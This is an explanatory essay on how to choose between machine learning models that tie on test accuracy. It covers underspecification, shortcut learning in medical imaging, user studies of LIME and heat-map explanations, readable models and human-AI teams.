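| Accuracy, ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Accuracy, heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Accuracy, strongly altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Accuracy, ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Disagreement between two copies, ImageNet photographs of the same objects | 24.5% | 9.4% |
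| Disagreement between two copies, ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

The 50 ResNet copies are about equally accurate on ordinary photographs. On pixelated ones, their accuracy varies more than 20 times as much. A copy one standard deviation above the average gets 22.1% right, and one the same distance below gets 17.3%. Choosing the copy with the best accuracy on ordinary photographs wouldn't have helped, because the researchers found no clear correlation between that accuracy and accuracy on the distorted images.

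The pixelation was at its most severe setting, and a classifier that is right a fifth of the time is useless anyway. ObjectNet is a more natural change, and average accuracy on it hardly varied from one copy to another. But the copies disagreed on half of the individual images, about twice as often as on ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object. Models that tie on the original test can therefore stay nearly tied in new conditions even though they give different answers in individual cases.

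D'Amour and colleagues found smaller but more practical differences in two medical systems. For one of them, they trained ten copies of a classifier that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The copies' AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. For two of the copies, they also compared predicted risk with how often patients had the disease. The match was nearly the same in both copies for each of the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different for the new one. This difference matters if a hospital relies on confidence scores to warn its doctors of errors and plans to buy a new type of camera.

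The other system identified skin conditions, and its ten copies differed in accuracy on particular skin types. For one of the darker types, with 798 test cases, the variation was larger than chance would usually produce (P = 0.03). For another type that had looked variable, chance could explain the variation (P = 0.29). The researchers call these results exploratory, and one P-value of 0.03 is weak evidence when several skin types were tested.

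Language models show the same pattern. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. The versions' ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then measured how much each version associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each occupation was about 0.3 in some versions and 0.7 in others. An employer comparing two versions on the original task could not tell which relied more on gender.

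Later models still have this problem. According to *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), the ratings depend more on which model does the rating than on which patient is rated. If so, switching to a different language model could change a clinic's depression scores even if its patients' condition stayed the same.

In theory, more accurate models could disagree either more or less often. Fewer errors leave less room for disagreement, but developers often reduce errors by using larger networks, which can draw more intricate boundaries between categories and so can differ in more ways. The BiT copies disagreed less than the ResNet copies, which fits the first effect. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) compared networks of different sizes and found that overall performance stayed stable while the cases affected by multiplicity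 changed from one size to another. It also describes cases that every model gets wrong in the same way. Comparing the models' answers cannot reveal those errors.

### A flaw that every model shares

The pneumonia data from the 1990s contain an error of this kind. Asthma seemed to protect patients because hospitals had treated asthmatics so aggressively. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) compared five methods for predicting which of the 14,199 patients in one of the project's datasets would die. Their AUCs on held-out patients ranged from 0.843 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, to 0.858 for the best method. About 470 of the 4,352 test patients died, so each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.01, and chance could easily account for the smaller differences.

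The best method was also readable. It computes a patient's risk score as

constant + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where each fⱼ is a curve showing how one feature changes the risk and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features. The model had 56 such terms, and a doctor could look at each one separately. The term for asthma lowered the risk, as the old rule had done. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, that these patients got care sooner and more of it.

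The project's logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could correct this by changing one weight. They assumed their neural networks had learned the same thing, which they could have fixed by, for instance, retraining without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. For example, if pregnant women had also received especially intensive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk of death. By rejecting the networks, the researchers accepted lower accuracy. On another of the project's datasets, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

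The dangerous model would score higher on held-out accuracy here, because correcting the asthma term should make predictions for the asthmatic test patients slightly worse. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, in which a model needs the spurious feature to get the best possible score on the collected data. They give the surgical ink around suspicious moles as another example. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, a model can reach the same score with or without the spurious feature, and the random seed may determine which kind the developer gets.

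Which model is better also depends on its use. Caruana (2022) notes in the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the uncorrected pneumonia model is right for an insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the usual care. The same model, with the same test score, must be corrected before a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

### X-rays that reveal where they came from

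Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that recognised the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way on similar data. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 images of patients without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital system. A network could therefore identify the positive cases from any consistent difference between the two sources, medical or not.

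The networks did well on held-out images from these sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models lost about as much. A second set of networks, trained on the Spanish images, also did well on held-out images from their own sources and poorly on the first collection. The Spanish images had been collected more carefully, with positive and negative images from the same region, but this was not enough to prevent the problem.

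Heat maps, which indicate what the networks were using, sometimes highlighted the lungs but often the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray, which had a different style in each source. They also highlighted image edges and the shoulders, which sat higher in the positive images. DeGrave and colleagues then checked these features by editing images. When they swapped the side markers in one pair of positive and negative images, the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose about a million-fold (13.85 on the log-odds scale), far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

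Suppose a hospital in 2020 had compared one of these networks with another that based its predictions only on the lungs. On held-out images from the original sources, the two might have been equally accurate, or the network that used the side markers might have been more accurate. That network's correct predictions would have relied on a feature unrelated to the disease, like those of the classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained to recognise wolves by the snow behind them.

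DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Their best argument is that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. For example, patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both of their collections, so some of the accuracy that remained on the Spanish images may also have been spurious. A heat map that highlighted the shoulders at least gave a reason to suspect this.

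But the first sign of a problem in their study was a drop in accuracy at other hospitals, which they could measure without explaining any single answer. They then used heat maps to find features to suspect, and edited the images to confirm that those features changed the networks' answers. An investigator who already suspected the side markers could have skipped the heat maps and edited the images. Stress tests, which check models under deliberately changed conditions, use the same idea.

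Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before anyone chooses a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses classifiers that each detect one suspicious property, such as image sharpness. If such a detector can tell the COVID-19 images in a dataset from the others, a diagnostic network trained on that dataset could do the same without learning anything about the disease. The detectors found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled. This method can't rule out shortcuts based on properties that the researchers didn't think to test.

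The hospital could not have used accuracy on the original test images to tell a network that relied on side markers from one that relied on lungs. An explanation could have helped, but so could a result from a different hospital or a description of the training data. A buyer who learned that nearly all the positive images came from journals and websites, and all the negative ones from one hospital system, would have had good reason to distrust the accuracy score, even without seeing a heat map.

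## Can people pick the better model from its explanations?

Suppose two skin classifiers are equally accurate on a hospital's test photographs, and the hospital can get explanations from both. The best-known evidence that the hospital could use these explanations to decide which one to install comes from experiments with LIME that Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016. The conclusions those experiments support depend partly on how LIME produces an explanation.

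### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME needs no access to a classifier's parameters, only the ability to submit inputs and read the outputs. It relies on the idea that even a complicated model may behave simply for inputs close to a given one. To explain why a classifier f called a photograph x "melanoma", LIME takes these steps:

1. It divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. In a text, words take the place of patches.
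2. It makes thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. A list z′ of ones and zeros records which patches of a copy z remain visible.
3. It submits every copy to the classifier and records the probability f(z) of "melanoma".
4. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original, πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance.
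5. It fits a linear model g, which adds up a number for each visible patch, to the recorded probabilities. Close copies count for more, and at most K patches may have a number other than zero.
6. It shows the user these patches. The number for each indicates how strongly it counted for or against "melanoma".

In symbols, the explanation is

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))².

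G is the family of simple models from which LIME selects g. L measures how badly g matches the classifier near x, and Ω penalises complexity. Here, Ω is infinite for any g with more than K features, which rules such models out.

As an invented example, take a photograph with only two patches, the lesion and a ruler beside it.

| Visible in the copy | Probability of melanoma |
|---|---|
| Lesion and ruler | 0.9 |
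| Lesion only | 0.3 |
| Ruler only | 0.8 |
| Neither | 0.2 |

The linear model 0.2 + 0.1 × lesion + 0.6 × ruler fits these four values exactly. LIME would therefore give the ruler six times the weight of the lesion, and a dermatologist would know something was wrong.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations are faithful by applying it to readable classifiers that used at most ten words from any review. LIME found more than 90% of the words that the classifiers had used. The researchers note that hiding patches of an image can't reveal that a model calls photographs "retro" because of their overall sepia tone. They also note that LIME's linear model may fit badly if the classifier behaves in a complicated way even close to the input.

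A hospital also has to decide which photographs to have explained. For text, LIME gives each word an importance score based on its weights across many explanations. It then picks cases one at a time, each time choosing the one whose explanation adds new words with the highest total importance. Ribeiro and colleagues left open how to do this for images, where a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another.

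### LIME's own experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models tied on validation accuracy, but with simulated users instead of people. They took reviews of books and DVDs and added ten artificial features. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, so using it could improve a model's validation accuracy. In the test data, each appeared in 10% of both classes, so it was useless. They then trained pairs of classifiers until they had two whose validation accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5 points.

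A program simulated the user. It took a few explanations from each classifier, marked every artificial feature in them as untrustworthy, and counted how many predictions depended on the marked features. It then chose the classifier with fewer such predictions. Over 800 runs, it picked the better classifier more often with LIME than with a method that removes words one by one. LIME's way of selecting cases helped most when the program used only a few.

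LIME's explanations therefore contained information that could break these ties. But the program recognised every artificial feature because the researchers had given it a list of them, which a dermatologist looking at a heat map does not have. The researchers also kept only pairs in which one classifier really was better, whereas two tied products may be equally good.

The experiment with people used two classifiers trained on online posts about Christianity and atheism. One learned from the original posts, and the other learned from a version that left out many of the words that wouldn't help classify other text. To estimate how well the classifiers would perform in the real world, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each topic.

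| Classifier trained on | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Online workers saw six posts with both classifiers' explanations side by side and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. About 100 people took part in each of four versions, which varied the explanation method and the way of picking posts. People were good at finding the better classifier in all four versions, and did best when LIME was used both to explain the predictions and to pick the posts.

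These classifiers weren't tied, and the worse one had the higher score on the usual accuracy measure. Explanations that can reveal the better model despite a misleading score should also be able to break a tie, so the result is encouraging in that respect. But the researchers had made the second classifier better by removing the kind of words that the explanations would highlight. The first relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers, which plainly have nothing to do with religion. Most pairs of medical classifiers won't differ so visibly.

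All four groups saw explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have chosen without them. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same collection of posts without noticing its problems. That makes it plausible that the explanations were responsible, but a control group without explanations would have shown whether they were.

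In a follow-up, workers with no knowledge of machine learning deleted words that they thought a classifier shouldn't use. After three rounds, each with different workers, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. Each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of work in total. This is a more direct benefit than choosing between models, because it gives the developer a new model instead of one of the original two.

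The third experiment used only one model, the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations clearly helped them identify the flaw. However, the researchers had trained a bad classifier on purpose, so anything that made the students more suspicious would have looked like an improvement. Including a sound classifier as well would have shown whether the students could tell the two apart.

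### Choosing when the outputs are identical

Two later studies came closer to testing how people choose between tied models. Both used three image classifiers that were right on 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5% of ordinary test photographs. Participants saw five photographs that all three classified the same way, so only the explanations differed. For each photograph, they picked the classifier they thought would be most accurate on new images. Without explanations, they could only have guessed, and would have been right a third of the time.

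In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023), 120 students and staff at a university in Singapore tried to pick the best classifier using explanations from either Grad-CAM or LIME. They chose correctly about 81% of the time with Grad-CAM and about 38% with LIME. Some participants then spent 15 minutes reading about the explanations, while others asked questions of what they thought was a chatbot but was a human expert. Reading made little difference. After talking to the expert, participants chose correctly 92% of the time with Grad-CAM and 53% with LIME.

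Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, replaced the expert with a language model trained to answer such questions, and added two more kinds of feature attribution, SHAP and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients adds up how the image model's output changes as a blank image gradually turns into the real one.

| Explanation | At first | After reading alone | After questioning the trained model |
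|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 79% | 84% | 92% |
| SHAP | 47% | 48% | 80% |
| LIME | 36% | 32% | 52% |
| Integrated gradients | 21% | 24% | 44% |

The figures in the last two columns are rough because each comes from only five people, while the first column averages 15 people per method. As in the larger study, some explanations let untrained people choose well, others left them doing hardly better than guessing, and a chance to ask questions helped.

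The questions also show that some people misunderstood the explanations. In the 2023 study, several participants thought Grad-CAM's heat map showed the warmth of the animal in the photograph, and asked how the classifier had measured it. Others thought LIME was part of the classifier.

Neither study shows that explanations identify the better of two models, because the researchers picked photographs on which the more accurate classifiers had the more reasonable explanations. They wanted to find out whether people understand explanations that contain useful information, and they acknowledge in both papers that explanations often contain none. A hospital can't pick photographs this way unless it already knows which classifier is better.

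The model with the more sensible explanation isn't always the better one. If a heat map highlights the skin around a mole instead of the mole itself, the classifier may be using the edge of the photograph, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis, or sun damage, which is a real risk factor for melanoma. A dermatologist who prefers a classifier that uses only the mole would be right in the first case and possibly wrong in the second.

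### When both models look reasonable

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, criticise the comparison of religious posts for making the choice too easy. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. If only one of two models uses the words a person would use, people can pick it without thinking about the explanations.

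To make the choice harder, they used three models that find answers to questions in Wikipedia passages. The best was a full-sized version of the language model BERT, and the second best was a smaller version that scored about 20 points lower on the usual measure. The researchers had trained the worst to find the last word of the question in the passage and give its first occurrence as the answer. For each question, participants saw the ten words that had mattered most to each of two models and chose the model they expected to perform better.

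| Choice | With simple gradients | With integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Best or worst model | 89% correct | 95% correct |
| Best or medium model | 85% correct | 52% correct |

A simple gradient measures how strongly a tiny change to a word would change the output. With either method, people easily recognised the worst model. With integrated gradients, they did no better than chance when the alternative was the medium model, despite the large 20-point gap. In about half of their comments on that comparison, they complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant. Integrated gradients may still have described the models more faithfully, as González and colleagues note, and an engineer might have made better use of them.

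An earlier part of the study was more favourable to explanations. Participants predicted a model's answer to each question and were then shown what it had answered. Without explanations, they predicted the worst model's answers correctly 16% of the time, despite practice. Highlighting important words raised this to 58% with integrated gradients and 69% with simple gradients. Some of this gain may have come from reading the answer off the highlights, since the highlighted words often included it. Even so, people who had seen only the model's behaviour failed to notice the very simple rule it followed.

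Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, included a group without explanations. They asked people with some experience of machine learning to compare two classifiers meant to detect buses and trains. One had learned from correct labels, and the other from data in which the pictures labelled as buses or trains showed cars, vans and trucks.

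Participants first studied 32 example images with both classifiers' answers and confidence. They then answered 15 questions. In 12 of them, they judged which classifier was more likely to be right about a particular image. In the other three, they chose which one a company should install at a station, given the kind of error it most wanted to avoid. Some participants saw heat maps only during the examples, and others saw them throughout.

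The researchers also designed an ideal heat map to estimate the most that heat maps could achieve. If a classifier had detected a bus or train, its map highlighted a vehicle if the image contained one. If it had detected neither, its map highlighted some other object. When both classifiers gave the same answer, the more confident one had the brighter highlight. Someone who understood these rules could have used the maps to work out the right answers to the questions about individual images.

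| Heat map | Shown with the examples only | Shown throughout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% correct | 67.8% correct |
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Ideal | 72.2% | 75.6% |

SmoothGrad averages simple gradients over several noisy copies of the image. No group, including the one shown the ideal map, differed significantly from the group without heat maps after correction for six comparisons. The drop with SmoothGrad shown throughout was close to significant (P = 0.010, with a threshold of 0.0083), so that display may have done harm.

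The study had only 42 participants in seven groups, about six in each. The published margins of error, about 10 points either way, appear to treat each group's 90 or so answers as if they all came from different people, so the real uncertainty is larger. Im and colleagues warn that they could have missed small improvements. Their result is therefore weak evidence that heat maps don't help people choose a model, but it does count against a large and reliable benefit.

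The ideal map seemed to help people describe the classifiers. Among those who saw it, 5 of 12 (41.7%) mentioned the most important difference, that one classifier reacted to cars, compared with 1 of 6 (16.7%) among those without explanations. With so few people, chance could easily account for the gap. Any improvement didn't lead to clearly better choices. Im and colleagues suggest that people who didn't mention the mistakes on cars may have noticed them but not thought them important enough.

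In a second task, people predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a classifier's answer. Heat maps may have distracted people from a simple pattern. Blurring never changed the answer when the classifier had found no bus or train. Five of the six people without explanations mentioned this, but only 3 of the 24 who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM did. Some of the others described elaborate theories about viewing angles or streaks of colour. This resembles the experiment on apartment prices, in which people who saw a model's weights overlooked something obviously odd about the apartment.

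### Flaws that nobody suspects

A hospital most needs help with shortcuts that its staff haven't thought of. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) first checked whether explanations reveal a shortcut. They placed every bird in their training images against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting classifier was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo that contained no animals. Heat maps from many methods correctly put weight on the background.

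The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells a dog-breed classifier. The testers saw images, predictions and heat maps, and said, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend selling it. The table gives the median ratings.

| Classifier | Simple gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
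| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With integrated gradients, the typical tester gave the normal classifier and the one that relied on the background the same rating. With the other two methods, the typical rating was 4 for the normal classifier and 2 for the one that relied on the background, which is a fairly clear warning. Most testers noticed that the heat maps didn't highlight the part of the image they had expected, but some still recommended the classifier that relied on the background. Testers rejected the classifier with wrong labels more firmly, mainly because its predictions were visibly wrong, a flaw that a developer can find by measuring accuracy.

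A follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), separated flaws the user already suspects from flaws the user doesn't. One classifier estimated age groups from X-rays of hands. The researchers had added a hospital's tag to all the training images of children before puberty, so the classifier learned to use the tag. They also planted stripes or a blurred background in other training sets.

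They confirmed that a classifier relied on such a signal by adding the signal to images without it. If more than 85% of these images switched to the class associated with the signal, they called the classifier spurious. A classifier for which fewer than 10% switched counted as normal. They then compared the explanations of spurious and normal classifiers in three situations:

- On images with the tag, heat maps of the spurious classifier did highlight it. They were less effective at revealing a blurred background, which has no distinct object to highlight.
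- On images without the tag, none of the methods reliably distinguished the spurious classifier from the normal one. Someone who didn't know about the tag, and so happened to inspect only ordinary X-rays, could easily have missed the problem.
- On images with the tag, heat maps of the normal classifier sometimes suggested that it relied on the tag when it didn't.

The false alarms are a particular problem for choosing between models, because they could lead a hospital to reject the sound one.

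The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend various dog-breed classifiers. They warned some participants about possible spurious signals. Participants saw either no explanation, SmoothGrad, a ranking of the most influential training images, or a concept score, which measures how much the classifier depends on a property the user names. None of the explanations enabled unwarned participants to detect reliance on a spurious signal. Only the concept score helped those who had been warned, and only when the signal was visible.

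The result for people who were not warned seems to conflict with the experiment on wolves and snow, in which explanations more than doubled the number of students who named the flaw. But snow fills much of a photograph, and the students saw a husky in snow that the classifier had called a wolf. Nearly half of them had thought of snow before they saw any explanation. The students may therefore have been closer to those who were warned.

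### Unstable, conflicting and manipulated explanations

Picking the better model is hard partly because people misread explanations or don't act on them. The explanations can also be unreliable. LIME tries a random sample of altered copies, and a photograph with 50 patches has more than a thousand trillion possible copies. With too few samples, two runs on the same photograph can produce different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 samples in their main experiments with text and considered the method fairly robust to chance.

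LIME's settings can change its explanation even without randomness. Suppose a network gives "melanoma" a probability of 0.9 if a photograph shows a suspicious lesion, a ruler or both, and 0.1 if it shows neither. In a photograph with both, hiding only the ruler doesn't change the probability, because the lesion is still visible. If LIME gives all four copies equal weight, the ruler's score is 0.40. If a smaller σ gives each copy with one hidden patch half the weight of the original, and the copy with two hidden patches a sixteenth, the ruler's score falls to 0.11. Neither score is an error, but a doctor could see 0.40 as a serious warning and ignore 0.11.

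The choice of photograph also affects the explanation. On a harmless mole with a ruler beside it, hiding the ruler lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, so the ruler scores 0.80 with either setting. A hospital that asked only for explanations of confirmed melanomas might never see how much this network depends on rulers.

Different explanation methods can also lead people to different conclusions about the same models. González and colleagues tested two methods on the same 120 questions, and people could tell the best model from the medium one with only one of the methods. If a hospital finds that one classifier looks more sensible under one method and another classifier does under a second, it first has to decide which method to trust. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) proposes tests for choosing between methods, and uses a model with a planted spurious feature to check whether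 the methods that score well also reveal the flaw. Such tests can rule out poor methods, but a method that reveals a planted flaw may still miss other kinds.

A developer can also build a model whose explanations hide how it works. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) cite four studies, including one by Slack and colleagues, as evidence that feature attributions are easy to manipulate. LIME is vulnerable because the altered copies of an input that it submits to the model don't look like real inputs. A dishonest developer could have the network base its answer on the lesion when it detects greyed-out patches, and otherwise use a rule that the developer wants to hide. LIME would then describe the harmless rule, because nearly all the copies it submits trigger that one. This is a serious concern for a bank's credit model, whose developer may want to hide a discriminatory rule, and perhaps less so for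 a hospital's skin classifier. In both cases, a buyer shouldn't treat the seller's explanations as independent evidence.

### Explanations as leads to follow up

Supporters of explanations can reply that people can check what a heat map suggests before they pick a model. If an explanation suggests that a network reacts to rulers, for example, the hospital can test this by adding rulers to photographs or removing them. DeGrave and colleagues did this with the side markers on chest X-rays. An unstable or unfaithful explanation then does less damage, because a wrong hypothesis wastes only the time spent testing it.

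In an experiment in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), participants read hotel reviews that a classifier had labelled genuine or fake, and edited them to make it less confident in its answer. They saw the effect of each change immediately. With a simple linear classifier, people without explanations reversed its answer on 8.2% of the practice reviews, while those who also saw the weight of each word reversed it on 36.7%. The weights showed them which words to try changing, and they could check each guess against the classifier's response.

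The highlights helped people less after Arora and colleagues took them away. People who had practised with highlights then reversed the classifier's answer about as often as those who had not (16% against 15%), though they lowered its confidence by more (8.9 points against 5.9). With a classifier based on BERT, practising with LIME or integrated gradients gave people no advantage on these later reviews. It did help to show them which words mattered across all reviews, which the researchers found by training a linear model to imitate the classifier. Someone choosing between models also needs to know how each one behaves in general, so this kind of summary may help them more than explanations of individual cases.

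The reply works only when the explanation gives the hospital something to test, such as a heat map that highlights a ruler. If the map highlights only the lesion, the network may still depend on background blur or on a tag missing from that photograph. The 2022 experiments by Adebayo and colleagues suggest that explanations will often fail to reveal flaws that nobody already suspects. A suspicious explanation is therefore a reason to investigate a classifier, but an explanation that looks fine is a poor reason to choose that classifier over another with the same score.

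The hospital's reason to choose also comes from the test rather than the explanation. Suppose it adds a ruler to 200 photographs of harmless moles, and one classifier changes its answer on 60 of them while the other changes its answer on 2. The hospital should then prefer the second, regardless of where the idea of testing rulers came from. A hospital that can run LIME on a classifier can always run this test too, because both require only submitting altered photographs and reading the answers.

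## What else can decide between equally accurate models?

Adding rulers to photographs is one way to choose between equally accurate classifiers without relying on an explanation. A hospital can also test both classifiers on photographs from elsewhere, prefer the simpler one, or measure how well its doctors do with each. Lenders and employers can also compare how the models treat different groups of people. Sometimes the best choice is to keep both models.

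### Changing the data

Suppose a test set has 500 melanomas and 500 naevi. Dermatologists tend to measure lesions that worry them, so 400 of the melanomas have a ruler beside them but only 50 of the naevi do. One classifier relies on the lesion itself, and the other relies heavily on the ruler.

| Photographs | Number | Lesion model right | Ruler model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma with ruler | 400 | 360 (90%) | 392 (98%) |
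| Melanoma without ruler | 100 | 90 (90%) | 50 (50%) |
| Naevus with ruler | 50 | 45 (90%) | 18 (36%) |
| Naevus without ruler | 450 | 405 (90%) | 440 (98%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |

The models tie on accuracy, and on balanced accuracy too. But a model's accuracy in any clinic depends on the mix of photographs taken there:

accuracy = Σ (share of photographs in a group × accuracy in that group).

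In a clinic that never uses rulers and sees as many melanomas as naevi, the lesion model would still be right 90% of the time. The ruler model would be right on 50% of the melanomas and 98% of the naevi, or 74% overall. If their errors within each group are unrelated, the two would disagree on about 62 of 200 photographs from this clinic. The formula for ties then gives a standard error of about 4 points for the gap in accuracy, so a gap of 16 points would be easy to detect.

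This test needs photographs with confirmed diagnoses from a second clinic that takes them differently. It doesn't require anyone to suspect the ruler beforehand. The test misses any shortcut that works equally well at both clinics, and it gives little evidence about how a model would perform at a third clinic that takes photographs in another way.

The hospital could test the models without new diagnoses by adding rulers to existing photographs or removing them. It could also split its original test results by whether a ruler is visible, as in the table. Both methods require someone to think of rulers. That idea might come from a heat map, a photographer who knows how the clinic works, or a doctor who has noticed odd mistakes. Since explanations often fail to reveal features nobody suspects, a hospital should get outside photographs even if the heat maps look reasonable.

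The ruler model works just as well in a clinic that takes photographs exactly as the original clinics did, but there is still reason to avoid it because the clinic's habits can change. If the clinic started measuring every lesion, the model would classify most harmless moles as melanomas.

### A model simple enough to read

If one of the tied models is readable, the hospital can inspect it for rules like the one that made asthma seem to protect pneumonia patients. Cynthia Rudin, the critic of post-hoc explanations, favours readable models for high-stakes decisions. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) argue in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* that a simple model is often almost as accurate as the best one when the Rashomon set is large, meaning that many models come close to the best one's accuracy. Their argument responds to the usual objection that simpler models are less accurate.

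They measure this with the Rashomon ratio, the share of all models of a given kind that belong to the set. Suppose the ratio is R, and k simple models lie scattered at random among the complex ones. The chance that none of the simple models is in the Rashomon set is about

(1 − R)ᵏ.

If 1% of all models are good, 459 simple models drawn at random would have a 99% chance of including at least one good one. Semenova and colleagues call this setting artificial because real simple models aren't a random sample of complex ones.

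Their more realistic argument requires two conditions. Every complex model must have a simple model close to it, with nearly the same outputs, and a small change in a model must cause only a small change in its error. One can picture the models as points on a map, with the good ones forming a region. If every point is within a mile of a simple model, any circle with a one-mile radius contains at least one simple model. If the good region can hold ten separate circles like this, it contains at least ten simple models.

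Semenova and colleagues admit that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. They suggest an indirect check, which *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (2021) describes as a rule of thumb. The developer runs several methods on the data, such as logistic regression, decision trees and neural networks. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. The check is easy to run, but it doesn't guarantee that such a model exists.

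The evidence comes mainly from tabular data, in which each case is a row of named features such as age or blood pressure. On 52 public datasets, Semenova and colleagues fitted decision trees of increasing depth or curves of increasing complexity. Every time, the best model's error fell and then levelled off, while the share of good models shrank. But they compared trees only with deeper trees, and curves only with more complex curves, so the results don't show that a readable model can match the best model of any kind.

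Of the five methods that Caruana and colleagues compared on pneumonia data, the best was readable. But on another of the pneumonia project's datasets, a neural network clearly beat logistic regression. Whether using a simple model reduces accuracy can depend on which simple models the developer tries.

The argument is much weaker for photographs and text. A doctor can understand a rule that adds points for age and asthma because those terms are meaningful to her, unlike a single pixel. A short rule about twenty pixels would also hardly detect a melanoma, so the condition that every good complex model has a simple one nearby almost certainly fails if the simple models work directly on pixels. Developers can partly avoid this problem by applying a simple rule to named criteria, as Chanda and colleagues did, but the network that detects the criteria remains unreadable.

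Someone can inspect and repair a readable model before anyone uses it. That is a stronger reason to prefer one than helping everyday users, which readability doesn't necessarily do. In the apartment experiments, people who saw a simple model's weights were less likely to correct its large errors.

There can also be many readable models that are equally accurate. The conflicting models for predicting rearrest that Marx and colleagues found were all simple weighted sums. Reading them would show how each one reached its prediction, but might give no reason to prefer one over another.

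### The better adviser

If a classifier only advises a doctor, the hospital can choose between models by how accurate the doctor and model are together. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) argues that the most accurate model is not always the best adviser, and that predictable performance may be worth a slight loss in the model's own accuracy.

The same reasoning applies to ties. In the following invented example, a doctor finds half of the lesions easy and half hard.

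| | Easy lesions | Hard lesions | All lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Model A alone | 80% | 95% | 87.5% |
| Model B alone | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Doctor, following A on hard lesions | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Doctor, following B on hard lesions | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |

Model A makes most of its errors on cases where the doctor is strong, so she can avoid them by relying on her own judgment there. Model B is strong on cases she already handles well without help. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) use a mathematical model to argue more generally that a team can beat its better member only if the two don't make too many of the same errors.

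To benefit from Model A, the doctor has to know which lesions to leave to it. She could learn this if its errors follow a visible pattern, for example if it fails on lesions covered by hair. But if she sees it fail on lesions she finds easy, she may wrongly stop relying on it for the hard ones.

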